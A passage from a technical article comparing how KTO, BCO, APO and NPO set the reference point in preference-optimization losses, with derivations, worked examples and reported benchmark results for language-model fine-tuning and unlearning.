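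A cap on length limits this effect, but in the 2025 code it can also cut an answer in one pairing and leave it whole in another. With a cap of 512 tokens for prompt and answer together, and 128 for the prompt if the pair exceeds that, a 450-token answer fits whole after its own 40-token prompt. If the shift joins it to a 200-token prompt, the pair is too long. The code cuts the prompt to 128 tokens and, because the pair is still too long, cuts the answer to about 380. The reference point is then estimated using only part of an answer that the loss uses in full.

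### Advice on batch size

The KTO paper recommends a batch size between 8 and 128. The formula works only with a microbatch of at least two, and a microbatch of exactly two is a poor choice because it has the largest bias in the calculations above.

TRL's advice on batch size has become stricter. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* for version 0.11.4 recommended an effective batch of 8 to 32, with no minimum per step, and suggested smaller batches or more passes over the data for small datasets. The current edition specifies at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch of 16 to 128. It also warns that a large effective batch does not make the KL estimate reliable if the batch per step is too small. This is consistent with how gradient accumulation works, since it does not enlarge the batch used for each estimate.

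TRL's code changed as well. Safety CLI, which reproduces TRL's release notes, lists a contribution titled "minor KTO setting changes + KL batch size" from the user kawine, presumably Kawin Ethayarajh. The same release renamed an argument that still had its old name in version 0.11.4, so the contribution came after that edition's advice. The version 1.2 edition of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* lists the trainer in TRL's experimental module, while the current edition lists it among the regular trainers and credits a developer with refactoring it. A run from 2024 and one from 2026 may therefore have used different estimators under the same name, so comparing them requires knowing which versions they used.

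Hugging Face gives the recommendation of 4 as a rule of thumb, without an experiment to support it. The ablation in the KTO paper doesn't test it either. It compared the estimate with a fixed zero, which gives little evidence of how much a noisier estimate hurts training. In the simplified model, going from 4 pairs to 16 halves both the noise and the bias. Where memory allows, it makes sense to fit more examples into each step first, then use accumulation to reach the desired effective batch size.

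A lower learning rate should also make the estimate less noisy, since log-ratios vary less when the model has moved less. Hugging Face says that at β = 0.1 the rate should typically not exceed 10⁻⁶ for most models, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Hugging Face sets its limit because performance degrades above a maximum rate that depends on β, and it does not mention the estimator. A team that uses the higher rate has more reason to use large microbatches.

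Reports of unstable KTO runs are easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether the reference point causes the instability. In the forum post *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a user describes training GPT-2, a small older model, on a version of UltraFeedback with their own code. Both the loss and the rewards fluctuated. The code shifts the answers as the paper does, but at each token it sums the divergence over the whole vocabulary, whereas the paper uses only the token that occurs in the answer. The code also multiplies the value of undesirable answers by five, and it ignores the first tokens of some answers because it assumes that every prompt in a batch is as long as the longest. Any of these could contribute to the fluctuation. A small batch could too, but the post does not give the batch size.

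## BCO: a running average of rewards as the reference point

KTO scores mismatched pairs to set its reference point because the matched answers have unusually high or low implied rewards. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the matched answers' rewards despite this. Its reference point is halfway between the average reward of the desirable answers and that of the undesirable ones, smoothed over many batches. Jung and colleagues derive it as the value that brings a loss for single answers closest to DPO's loss for pairs. It is not meant to measure the model's drift.

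BCO treats training as a classification problem. Write s = β r_θ(x, y) for an answer's implied reward multiplied by β, its scaled reward, and δ for the reference point in the same units. The classifier gives the answer a probability of σ(s − δ) of being desirable. The difference s − δ is the classifier's logit, the logarithm of the odds. Training minimises the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy:

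L_BCO = E_desirable[ −log σ(s − δ) ] + E_undesirable[ −log σ(δ − s) ]

With δ held constant, a desirable answer has a gradient weight of β σ(δ − s) and an undesirable one β σ(s − δ). As in DPO, the weight approaches zero only when the answer is far on the correct side of the reference point. A desirable answer far below δ keeps nearly the full weight β, whereas KTO would give it almost none. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equally, but this means that mislabelled answers keep their weight too.

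### An upper bound on the DPO loss

The link to DPO needs only a few lines of algebra. Take a pair with scaled rewards s_w for the preferred answer and s_l for the rejected one, and let a = s_w − δ and b = δ − s_l. Their sum is s_w − s_l, the scaled margin, which does not contain δ. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the BCO loss of the pair is

log[ (1 + e^(−a)) (1 + e^(−b)) ] = log[ 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b) ]

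and the DPO loss is log[ 1 + e^(−(a+b)) ]. The two extra terms in the BCO loss are always positive, so the BCO loss exceeds the DPO loss for every pair and every δ. The same is then true of the averages.

Jung and colleagues call the two extra terms together the error term:

e^(−a) + e^(−b) = e^(δ − s_w) + e^(s_l − δ)

The product of the two terms is e^(s_l − s_w), whatever δ is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which requires δ − s_w = s_l − δ, or

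δ = (s_w + s_l) / 2

The best reference point for a pair is therefore the midpoint of its two rewards. The DPO loss does not depend on δ, so the midpoint also gives the smallest gap between the two losses.

When the reference point is midway between the two rewards, a and b are both half the scaled margin, and the BCO loss becomes −2 log σ( (s_w − s_l)/2 ). This is twice the DPO loss with β halved. For such a pair, BCO at β = 0.1 has the same optimum as DPO at β = 0.05, and it saturates at twice the margin that DPO does at β = 0.1. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore also compares two strengths of regularisation. Liu and colleagues' experiments showed how much DPO can gain from a smaller β.

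As in DPO, the loss also stays the same when both answers become less probable by the same factor, because the midpoint falls with their rewards. With δ fixed at zero instead of at the midpoint, a drop of 3 in both rewards would multiply e^(−s_w) by 20. Jung and colleagues argue that the error term shrinks during training even without a shift, because preferred answers gain reward and rejected ones lose it. That argument fails when preferred answers lose probability, as they often do under DPO.

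A small upper bound guarantees a small DPO loss, but the policy that minimises the bound may not minimise the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### From pairs to class averages

Single answers have no partner, so nobody can compute the midpoint of a pair. Jung and colleagues put the class averages in the place of the two rewards:

δ = ½ ( E_desirable[ s ] + E_undesirable[ s ] )

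If the data consist of pairs, δ is the average of the pairs' midpoints. In the four-answer example, with β = 0.1, the scaled rewards are +2 for A, +0.5 for B, −1.5 for C and −4 for D. The desirable answers average 1.25 and the undesirable ones −2.75, so δ = −0.75, or −7.5 nats before scaling by β. The table omits the common factor β from the weights, and its last column pairs A with C and B with D.

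| | δ = 0 | δ = −0.75 | each pair's own midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight of A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| weight of B | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| weight of C | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| weight of D | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A and B together | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| C and D together | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| average error term per pair | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| average BCO loss per pair | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

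The shift moves the surplus of weight from the desirable answers to the undesirable ones and makes it smaller. KTO's reference point could not do this, because the clamp keeps it at or above zero. The bound is still loose, since the average DPO loss of the two pairs is only 0.02.

The theorem about the midpoint applies to one pair at a time, and a shared δ can increase the error term of individual pairs. Moving δ from 0 to −0.75 lowers the error term of B–D from 0.62 to 0.33 but raises that of A–C from 0.36 to 0.54. The average error term of the two pairs is smallest at δ = −0.56, not −0.75, because it depends on averages of exponentials, while the formula uses averages of rewards. Using the class averages is a reasonable but unproven approximation.

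Averages are also sensitive to extreme rewards, so an answer that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can still shift the reference point for every other answer. If D fell from −40 to −80 nats, its own weight would stay close to zero, but δ would drop from −0.75 to −1.75, raising C's weight from 0.32 to 0.56 and lowering B's from 0.22 to 0.10.

### Why BCO keeps a moving average

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the class averages. With A and C in one batch and B and D in the next, the estimate would jump from +0.25 to −1.75. To make training more stable, Jung and colleagues compute δ with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new estimate δ̂ into the old value:

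δ_new = ρ δ_old + (1 − ρ) δ̂

With ρ = 0.9 and δ starting at −0.75, the batch with A and C moves δ to −0.65, whereas a batch with B and D would have moved it to −0.85. If batches are independent and equally noisy, the moving average has 23% of the standard deviation of a single-batch estimate, about the same as pooling 19 batches. But δ lags behind the model, by nine updates if the true midpoint falls steadily. A fall of 0.01 per update therefore leaves δ too high by 0.09, which is small compared with the jumps between batches.

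KTO estimates its reference point from scratch on every microbatch. BCO's moving average carries information over from earlier batches, which helps most when hardware is limited. It also needs no forward passes beyond those used to compute the loss, and because it is not clamped, errors above and below the true value can cancel out.

### Liked and disliked answers from different prompts

Unpaired data bring a second problem, which a better estimate of δ does not solve. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the TRL library's manual page for BCO, gives the example of a deployed model that is good at writing and poor at programming. Most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from programming prompts, so a classifier can predict many labels from the topic alone.

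Bayes' rule shows what the policy learns from such data. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of the desirable and undesirable examples. With equal weight on the two classes, the cross-entropy is lowest when the logit equals the logarithm of p₊(x, y)/p₋(x, y), which splits into two parts:

s − δ = log[ p₊(x) / p₋(x) ] + log[ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ]

The second part compares answers to the same prompt. The first depends only on the prompt, so it carries no information about which answer is better. Suppose programming prompts make up 20% of the desirable examples and 80% of the undesirable ones, and writing prompts make up the rest. For programming, the first part is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives −13.9 nats, so the loss pushes programming answers in the data towards about a millionth of the probability they would have based on quality alone. In paired data, the first part cancels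 because both answers share the prompt.

The preprint of 2024 proposed to correct this with a density ratio. If each undesirable example has the weight

w(x) = p₊(x) / p₋(x)

then the weighted undesirable examples have the same mix of prompts as the desirable ones, and the first part of the logit disappears. In the example, programming prompts get a weight of 0.25 and writing prompts a weight of 4, which turns the undesirable mix of 80% and 20% into 20% and 80%.

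Nobody knows p₊ and p₋ for real prompts, but a second, much smaller classifier can estimate their ratio. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the classifier uses the vector to predict the probability q that the prompt comes from the desirable set. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of prompts from both sets, then w = q/(1 − q). Otherwise, w is q/(1 − q) multiplied by the number of undesirable prompts and divided by the number of desirable ones.

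TRL still offers this correction as an option called underlying distribution matching. By default, it gives the classifier 1,024 prompts and keeps the estimated ratio between 0.5 and 10. These limits prevent extreme weights, but they can undo part of the correction. In the example, the lower limit raises the weight of programming prompts from 0.25 to 0.5. Programming then makes up a third of the weighted undesirable data instead of a fifth, and the loss still wrongly pushes its answers down by 6.9 nats.

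Unequal weights also make the gradient noisier. The weights 0.25 and 4 reduce the effective sample size of the undesirable examples to about 31% of their number. If a topic never occurs among the desirable examples, its ideal weight is zero, so a full correction would discard all undesirable examples on that topic.

There is little direct evidence for the density-ratio correction. The preprint motivated it with the StableLM experiments, in which KTO did badly on data where topic and label were correlated. Jung and colleagues dropped both the experiments and the correction from the version they published in July 2025. The argument from Bayes' rule does not depend on those experiments, but how much the correction helps in practice is an open question.

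### BCO, KTO and DPO on the same data

In the preprint's test on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, KTO gained about half as much as DPO. The published paper replaces that test with larger and newer ones. Jung and colleagues took four base models, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback or Capybara, a smaller dataset of conversations. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned models with DPO, KTO, BCO, and the BCO loss with δ fixed at zero. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data, and each figure is an average over three random seeds.

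KTO and the BCO loss with δ = 0 both improved on ordinary fine-tuning but fell short of DPO in most settings. BCO itself roughly matched DPO. It did better than DPO with the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The paper's most informative comparison is between BCO and the same loss with δ = 0. The two runs share the data, learning rate, β and shape of the loss, so the difference in results comes from the reference point. Part of that difference may be due to answer length. On Capybara, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 417 tokens per answer after BCO and 324 with δ = 0. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 333 and 283. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to ignore length, but length may still have affected its judgments.

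Jung and colleagues also compared the losses on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores for two answers to each prompt. For DPO, they treated the higher-scoring answer as preferred and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For KTO and BCO, they labelled answers with the top score of 4 as desirable and all others as undesirable. BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat DPO only with the two small ones.

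The labels may explain some of BCO's lead here. About 39% of the 14,442 single answers were desirable. Since tied pairs were excluded, a pair could contain at most one answer with the top score, so roughly 77% of the pairs had one desirable answer and 23% had none. In that 23%, DPO raises the less bad answer relative to the other without using the information that neither was good enough, while BCO treats both as undesirable.

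The next table gives results for two chat models after training on HelpSteer2. NCA (noise contrastive alignment) is a related loss that needs several answers per prompt. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

| Training | Llama: MT-Bench | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: MT-Bench | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
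| DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 8.19 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 8.48 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| NCA | 8.32 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 8.45 | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scored above KTO in all six columns. Its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard could be noise, because the confidence intervals there extend about two points in each direction. BCO and DPO both slightly lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen, which had already been trained extensively. BCO's clearest gain over DPO is 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama, where the standard deviations across seeds are below half a point.

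### What held KTO back

Jung and colleagues blame KTO's weaker results on its reference point. When they trained the larger Llama model on Capybara, the estimate of z₀ fell to zero early and stayed there. With z₀ at zero, KTO has the same reference point as the BCO loss with δ = 0, and the two runs ended with similar win rates and answer lengths.

The BCO paper explains the role of its reference point, δ, through the average implied reward of the training answers. The models had just learned to produce the preferred answers, so the dataset's answers roughly resemble samples from the reference policy. The average implied reward of such samples can only be zero or negative, and it should fall as the policy learns. A reference point at zero works against this, because the loss pushes the rewards of desirable answers above zero and those of undesirable answers below it, which keeps the average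 near zero. BCO's δ is a running average of rewards, so it can fall with the average.

Their measurements fit this account. The policies trained with BCO and DPO moved about equally far from the reference policy, while KTO and the loss with δ = 0 stayed much closer. They measure this distance as KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the reverse of the divergence that KTO uses, and estimate it as minus the average implied reward of the training answers. Because a fall in the probability of preferred answers raises this estimate, the win rates are better evidence that the additional movement was useful.

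Still, Ethayarajh and colleagues predict the collapse to zero when KTO follows fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, and they regard zero as acceptable in that case. The experiment by Jung and colleagues shows that zero can be a poor choice for a cross-entropy loss, but it does not include a matching run of KTO's own loss with a reference point below zero.

The training settings also put KTO at a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for all methods, 5 × 10⁻⁷ on UltraFeedback and Capybara and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the main comparison on HelpSteer2. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of this size, which is 10 times the first rate and 25 times the second. Too low a learning rate would also be expected to produce a policy that stays close to its reference and gains little.

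KTO may have been at another disadvantage in the HelpSteer2 comparison. According to the appendix, only 39% of the examples were desirable, and Jung and colleagues set λ_U to 1.58 to correct the imbalance. But λ_U multiplies the undesirable examples, which were already in the majority. With that setting, the undesirable examples would count 2.5 times as much in total as the desirable ones, whereas KTO's recommended range has the desirable examples counting 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. Jung and colleagues may have meant λ_D, which would have balanced the two groups exactly. For BCO they repeated desirable examples instead, so a misprint would affect only how KTO's results are interpreted.

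KTO did better in comparisons by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who developed it. They trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three preference datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. They also tested Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of volunteer-written conversations. KTO's answers won 65.2% of comparisons with the dataset's answers and DPO's won 60.0%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

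The learning rate alone cannot explain why the two groups disagree, since Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran most of their experiments at DPO's rate. Their effective batch of 32 was half the preprint's 64, so their models took twice as many steps per pass over the same data. Prior fine-tuning may be a more important difference. KTO's clear wins over DPO on the Llama models came without it, while the published UltraFeedback and Capybara runs of Jung and colleagues always included it. The two groups disagree much less about models that were fine-tuned first, where one found the two methods about equal and the other found KTO somewhat worse.

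The two papers differ more sharply on the logarithm. In the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO did much worse with a logarithmic value function, which has the same shape as BCO's loss. That variant kept KTO's reference point, so the ablation doesn't test BCO, but it does suggest that BCO's results depend on combining the logarithm with the shifted δ. Neither paper includes an experiment with KTO's logistic value function and BCO's reference point, which would separate the effect of the logarithm from that of δ.

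### An outside test in personalisation

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on BCO and compares it with KTO on a task neither was designed for: training a model to write like one user. That user's past texts were the desirable answers, and other users' texts were the undesirable ones. Each text answered its own prompt, so the desirable and undesirable texts differed in their prompts as well as their style.

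Ma and colleagues tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on five tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a generated text shares with what the user wrote. All the methods below the first row started from the general task model. CoPE is a method based on DPO, and C-BPO is their new method.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Forum posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
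|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| general task model | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

BCO beat KTO on every task, by 0.003 to 0.017. Both scored below plain fine-tuning on the user's texts, and both made the model worse on the headline and paper-title tasks. Ma and colleagues trained KTO and BCO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which again is low for KTO, so this comparison does not remove the doubt about the earlier comparisons. CoPE's lead over BCO is weak evidence about how the two losses compare, because CoPE generates its own rejected answers for each of the user's prompts.

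Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to overlap. Another user's headline is undesirable as an imitation of this user, but it is still a competent headline, and BCO lowers its probability along with the skills that both users share. C-BPO assumes that a fraction α of the other users' texts resembles what the target user might have written. Writing ℓ₊ = −log σ(s − δ) and ℓ₋ = −log σ(δ − s) for the two halves of BCO's loss, it minimises

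E_own[ ℓ₊ ] + max( 0, E_others[ ℓ₋ ] − α E_own[ ℓ₋ ] ) / (1 − α)

The subtraction removes the part of the undesirable loss that falls on texts like the user's own, and the division rescales the remainder. The maximum prevents a flexible model from driving that remainder below zero. Ma and colleagues estimate α by training a classifier on text embeddings to recognise the target user. If the classifier gives the user's held-out texts an average probability of 0.8 and other people's texts 0.2, then α is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This resembles the density-ratio correction but uses one number for the whole dataset instead of a separate weight for each prompt.

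They also changed the moving average. Other users' texts usually far outnumber the target user's, and they warn that BCO's δ drifts towards the larger class because it averages all the rewards in a batch together. But the BCO formula they print, like the one in the original paper, averages each class separately and so would not drift. With the class averages from the four-answer example, +1.25 and −2.75, and three undesirable answers for every desirable one, code that pools the rewards would get −1.75 for the batch, while code that takes the midpoint of the class averages would get −0.75.

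C-BPO keeps a moving average for each class and uses the midpoint of the two as its reference point. A batch containing only one class therefore updates only that class's average. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 40 users with the longest histories, varying the number of other users' texts per text from the target user. Without the separate averages, performance dropped as the ratio moved away from one. At a ratio of 1.5 and with little data from the user, it fell below that of plain fine-tuning. With the separate averages, the ratio mattered much less. The choice of estimator also mattered less when there was enough data from the user. The test introduced smoothing and separate averages together, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

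## A reference point fixed at zero

A loss function can also fix the reference point at zero by using the implied reward unchanged. An answer then counts as a gain if the trained policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does, and as a loss if it gives the answer a lower one. This makes no difference at the first training step, because DPO, KTO and BCO normally start with a reference point of zero too, but the methods diverge as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

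With a fixed zero, the gradient weight of an answer depends on that answer alone, so the division into microbatches no longer matters, and a microbatch can hold a single example. But the loss doesn't correct for the model's overall drift. Suppose training has made all text in the dataset's style 15 nats more probable. A desirable answer at +15 has risen no more than the rest, but the loss counts it as a gain of 15 nats. On KTO's logistic curve with β = 0.1, the answer's weight has already fallen to 60% of the maximum, whereas a reference point of 15 would leave it at the maximum.

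### APO-zero and APO-down

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, chose zero for a reason unrelated to noise. Because DPO controls only the margin between the two answers in a pair, both can become more probable, or both less. Which of these improves the model depends on whether the preferred answer is better than what the model would write itself, and the pair does not record that. If preferred answers score 8 out of 10, rejected ones 6, and the model's own 9, then making the preferred answers more probable can make the model worse. This case is realistic because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

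Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is their name for losses that control each answer's own reward as well as the margin. With s_w and s_l for the scaled rewards of the preferred and rejected answers (β times the implied reward), the two main versions are

L_zero = −σ(s_w) + σ(s_l)

L_down = σ(s_w) − σ(s_w − s_l)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss equals KTO's loss for the two answers with z₀ = 0, minus a constant of 1. Each answer's gradient therefore has the same weight as in KTO, β σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is largest at s = 0.

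In APO-down, the first term lowers the preferred answer, and the second widens the margin. Write δ(t) for σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). A gradient descent step then lowers the rejected answer with weight β δ(s_w − s_l) and lowers the preferred one with weight

β [ δ(s_w) − δ(s_w − s_l) ]

At the first step the bracket is zero, so the gradient acts only on the rejected answer. Once the rejected answer's probability has fallen, the bracket turns positive and the preferred answer's probability also starts to fall. Because δ is symmetric around zero, the bracket returns to zero when s_w = s_l/2. For a given drop in the rejected answer's log-probability, the loss is therefore lowest when the preferred answer's log-probability has dropped half as much.

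The four-answer example shows how differently the losses treat the same pairs, A with C and B with D. The table omits the common factor β.

| Answer | Label | APO-zero | APO-down | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+20 nats) | preferred | up, 0.105 | down, 0.077 | up, 0.029 |
| B (+5) | preferred | up, 0.235 | down, 0.224 | up, 0.011 |
| C (−15) | rejected | down, 0.149 | down, 0.028 | down, 0.029 |
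| D (−40) | rejected | down, 0.018 | down, 0.011 | down, 0.011 |

DPO now produces almost no update on these pairs. APO-zero still updates B and C, the two answers whose probabilities have changed least, while most of APO-down's update reverses the increases in the probabilities of A and B.

APO-zero is the better choice when the preferred answers are generally better than the model's own, and APO-down is better when they are worse. The same reasoning applies to labels on single answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that whether an answer is desirable depends on the model, since an answer that would improve a weak model may make a strong one worse.

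### Testing the rule

To test the rule, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets of about 30,000 pairs each from the same UltraFeedback prompts and used them to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

- In the "off-policy" set, both answers came from other models, mostly weaker ones.
- In the "on-policy" set, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.
- In the CLAIR set, Llama wrote the rejected answer and GPT-4-turbo revised it as lightly as possible to make the preferred one.
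- In the "stronger preferred" set, Llama again wrote the rejected answer, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred one from scratch.

They trained for 18 passes with β = 0.1 and tested the model after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change over the 18 checkpoints, in points, on the benchmark's June and August 2024 versions. Llama started at 41.45 on the June version and 40.5 on the August version. KTO-pair applies KTO's loss to both answers of a pair, with the KL divergence as the reference point.

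| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off-policy | −0.74 / 2.85 | −2.89 / 1.18 | −1.99 / 1.26 | 0.64 / 3.52 |
| on-policy | 0.56 / 2.71 | −0.51 / 1.13 | 0.02 / 2.19 | 1.60 / 3.06 |
| CLAIR | −1.68 / 2.77 | 0.79 / 2.92 | 2.93 / 4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |
| stronger preferred | −6.94 / −4.40 | −5.21 / 0.50 | −2.72 / −12.02 | −12.51 / 0.16 |

The rule predicts the winner on the off-policy data, where APO-down came first, and on CLAIR, where APO-zero came first. Training on CLAIR with APO-down made the model clearly worse on both versions.

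The on-policy result is less clear. The preferred answers were slightly better than Llama's average, so under the rule APO-zero should have done better. Its best checkpoint did beat APO-down's by about a point on each version, but APO-down was ahead on average and gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (7.63 points against 5.51). Perhaps the rule is less useful when the preferred answers are about as good as the model's own.

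The stronger-preferred data are an exception. GPT-4-turbo's answers were better than Llama's, yet APO-zero lowered the score on both versions, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers did better than any pairwise loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences within the pairs. On average the two answers shared 24% of their distinct tokens, against 43% in CLAIR, so the loss could separate them by features unrelated to quality. Fixing the reference point at zero determines the direction in which each answer moves, but the model can still learn those irrelevant features.

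The best result was APO-zero on CLAIR, with a gain of 7.65 points on the June version of the benchmark, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. This gain is optimistic because it is the highest of 18 checkpoints scored on the test itself. The benchmark has 988 questions, so a single score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best gain on the August version was 5.95 points.

On held-out pairs from all four datasets, APO-zero gave both answers the highest rewards and APO-down gave them the lowest. DPO's rewards first followed APO-zero's and then moved towards APO-down's, which is the familiar fall in the rewards of preferred answers. DPO did not have the best average or the best checkpoint on any dataset.

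### Zero against an estimated KL divergence

KTO-pair and APO-zero have the same curve and differ only in the reference point, so the table also compares using an estimated KL divergence with using zero. Zero did better in seven of eight cells, though by less than one point in three of them. The exception is the collapse on the stronger-preferred data in the August version.

In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues repeated the comparison on single answers by splitting each pair in two. They trained with both standard KTO and APO-zero-unpaired, which is KTO with the KL term set to zero.

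| Dataset | KTO | Zero | Hours, KTO | Hours, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off-policy | −2.70 / 1.31 | −3.67 / 0.66 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| on-policy | 1.28 / 2.70 | 1.31 / 3.92 | 19.7 | 13.8 |
| CLAIR | 1.47 / 4.12 | −1.49 / 1.13 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| stronger preferred | −4.73 / −1.18 | −4.57 / 0.50 | 19.1 | 12.6 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that neither loss is best overall but that each dataset has a clear winner. The claim of a clear winner is too strong for the on-policy and stronger-preferred data in the June version, where the averages differ by less than 0.2 points. The CLAIR result is puzzling because a reference point of zero beat the KL estimate by 2.1 points with pairs in the June version but lost by 3.0 with single answers.

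The reference point can't explain this reversal. Summed over a pair, the paired and unpaired versions of APO-zero are the same loss apart from a constant, yet their averages on CLAIR differ by 4.4 points in June and 3.3 in August. The two versions differ in which answers share an update and, if the effective batch stayed at 16, in the number of updates, because an unpaired batch holds half as many answers. If such details can change the score by four points, a difference of one to three points between a reference point of zero and an estimated one is weak evidence that either is better.

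The time saved is more certain. Based on the listed times, KTO took 40% to 54% longer than the version with the reference point fixed at zero, because it has to score the mismatched pairs. The figure in the text is up to 60%.

Hugging Face includes the unpaired version in TRL's KTO trainer as "apo_zero_unpaired" and recommends it when the desirable answers are thought to be better than the model's default output. Because this option has no KL term to estimate, it doesn't need KTO's sequential sampling or its minimum batch of two per device, so users can shuffle the data during training and accumulate gradients one example at a time. It doesn't work with the Liger kernel, a set of faster, memory-saving GPU routines, so users with limited memory may lose part of what they save by dropping the KL estimate.

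### Training on undesirable answers alone

Some training sets contain no desirable answers. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of certain training texts, called the forget set, because they are private, copyrighted or dangerous. Ideally, it would produce the same model as training from scratch without those texts. The simplest method that takes less compute than retraining is gradient ascent, which lowers log π_θ(y | x) for every answer in the forget set at a constant rate. Nothing in the method limits this decrease, and the model soon writes gibberish.

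Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred answer's reward. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) minimises the average over the forget set of

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −β r_θ(x, y) )

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the undesirable half of BCO's loss with δ fixed at zero. Differentiating gives the gradient of log π_θ(y | x) multiplied by

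W = 2 σ(β r_θ) = 2 π_θ^β / ( π_θ^β + π_ref^β )

Gradient ascent has W = 1 throughout. NPO also starts at 1, but with β = 0.1 its weight falls to 0.24 when the answer's log-probability has dropped by 20 nats and to 0.04 at 40. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. If an undesirable answer becomes more probable, NPO's weight approaches 2, whereas KTO's weight fades above the reference point.

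The weight W slows NPO more as an answer's log-probability falls. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by one nat, and NPO with β = 0.1 scales each step by W. A drop of 20 nats then takes 20 steps with gradient ascent and about 42 with NPO. A drop of 60 nats takes 60 steps with gradient ascent and about 2,040 with NPO. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

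The NPO paper reports tests on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters was first trained on all of them and then trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares this model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, so a value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference. When the model was trained to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

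KTO was among the methods that failed at 5% and 10%, but we can infer little from this about estimated reference points. If KTO trains only on undesirable answers, it makes texts like them less probable, so the average log-ratio of the mismatched pairs is likely to be negative, in which case the clamp sets the estimate to zero. Both methods would then have the same reference point and differ in their curves.

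Raising the weight of the extra training on the remaining authors from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and general ability, while a weight of 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this term preserves sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent answers with wrong facts, as the retrained model would. NPO's own loss determines only how far an answer's probability falls. Like DPO's loss, it doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. Hugging Face advises a cautious learning rate when running its KTO trainer on undesirable answers alone.

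### Equal drops from unequal starting points

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing answers with the reference policy misallocates effort, a problem it calls reference model bias. NPO weights each answer by how far its probability has fallen relative to the reference policy, but some answers need to fall further than others.

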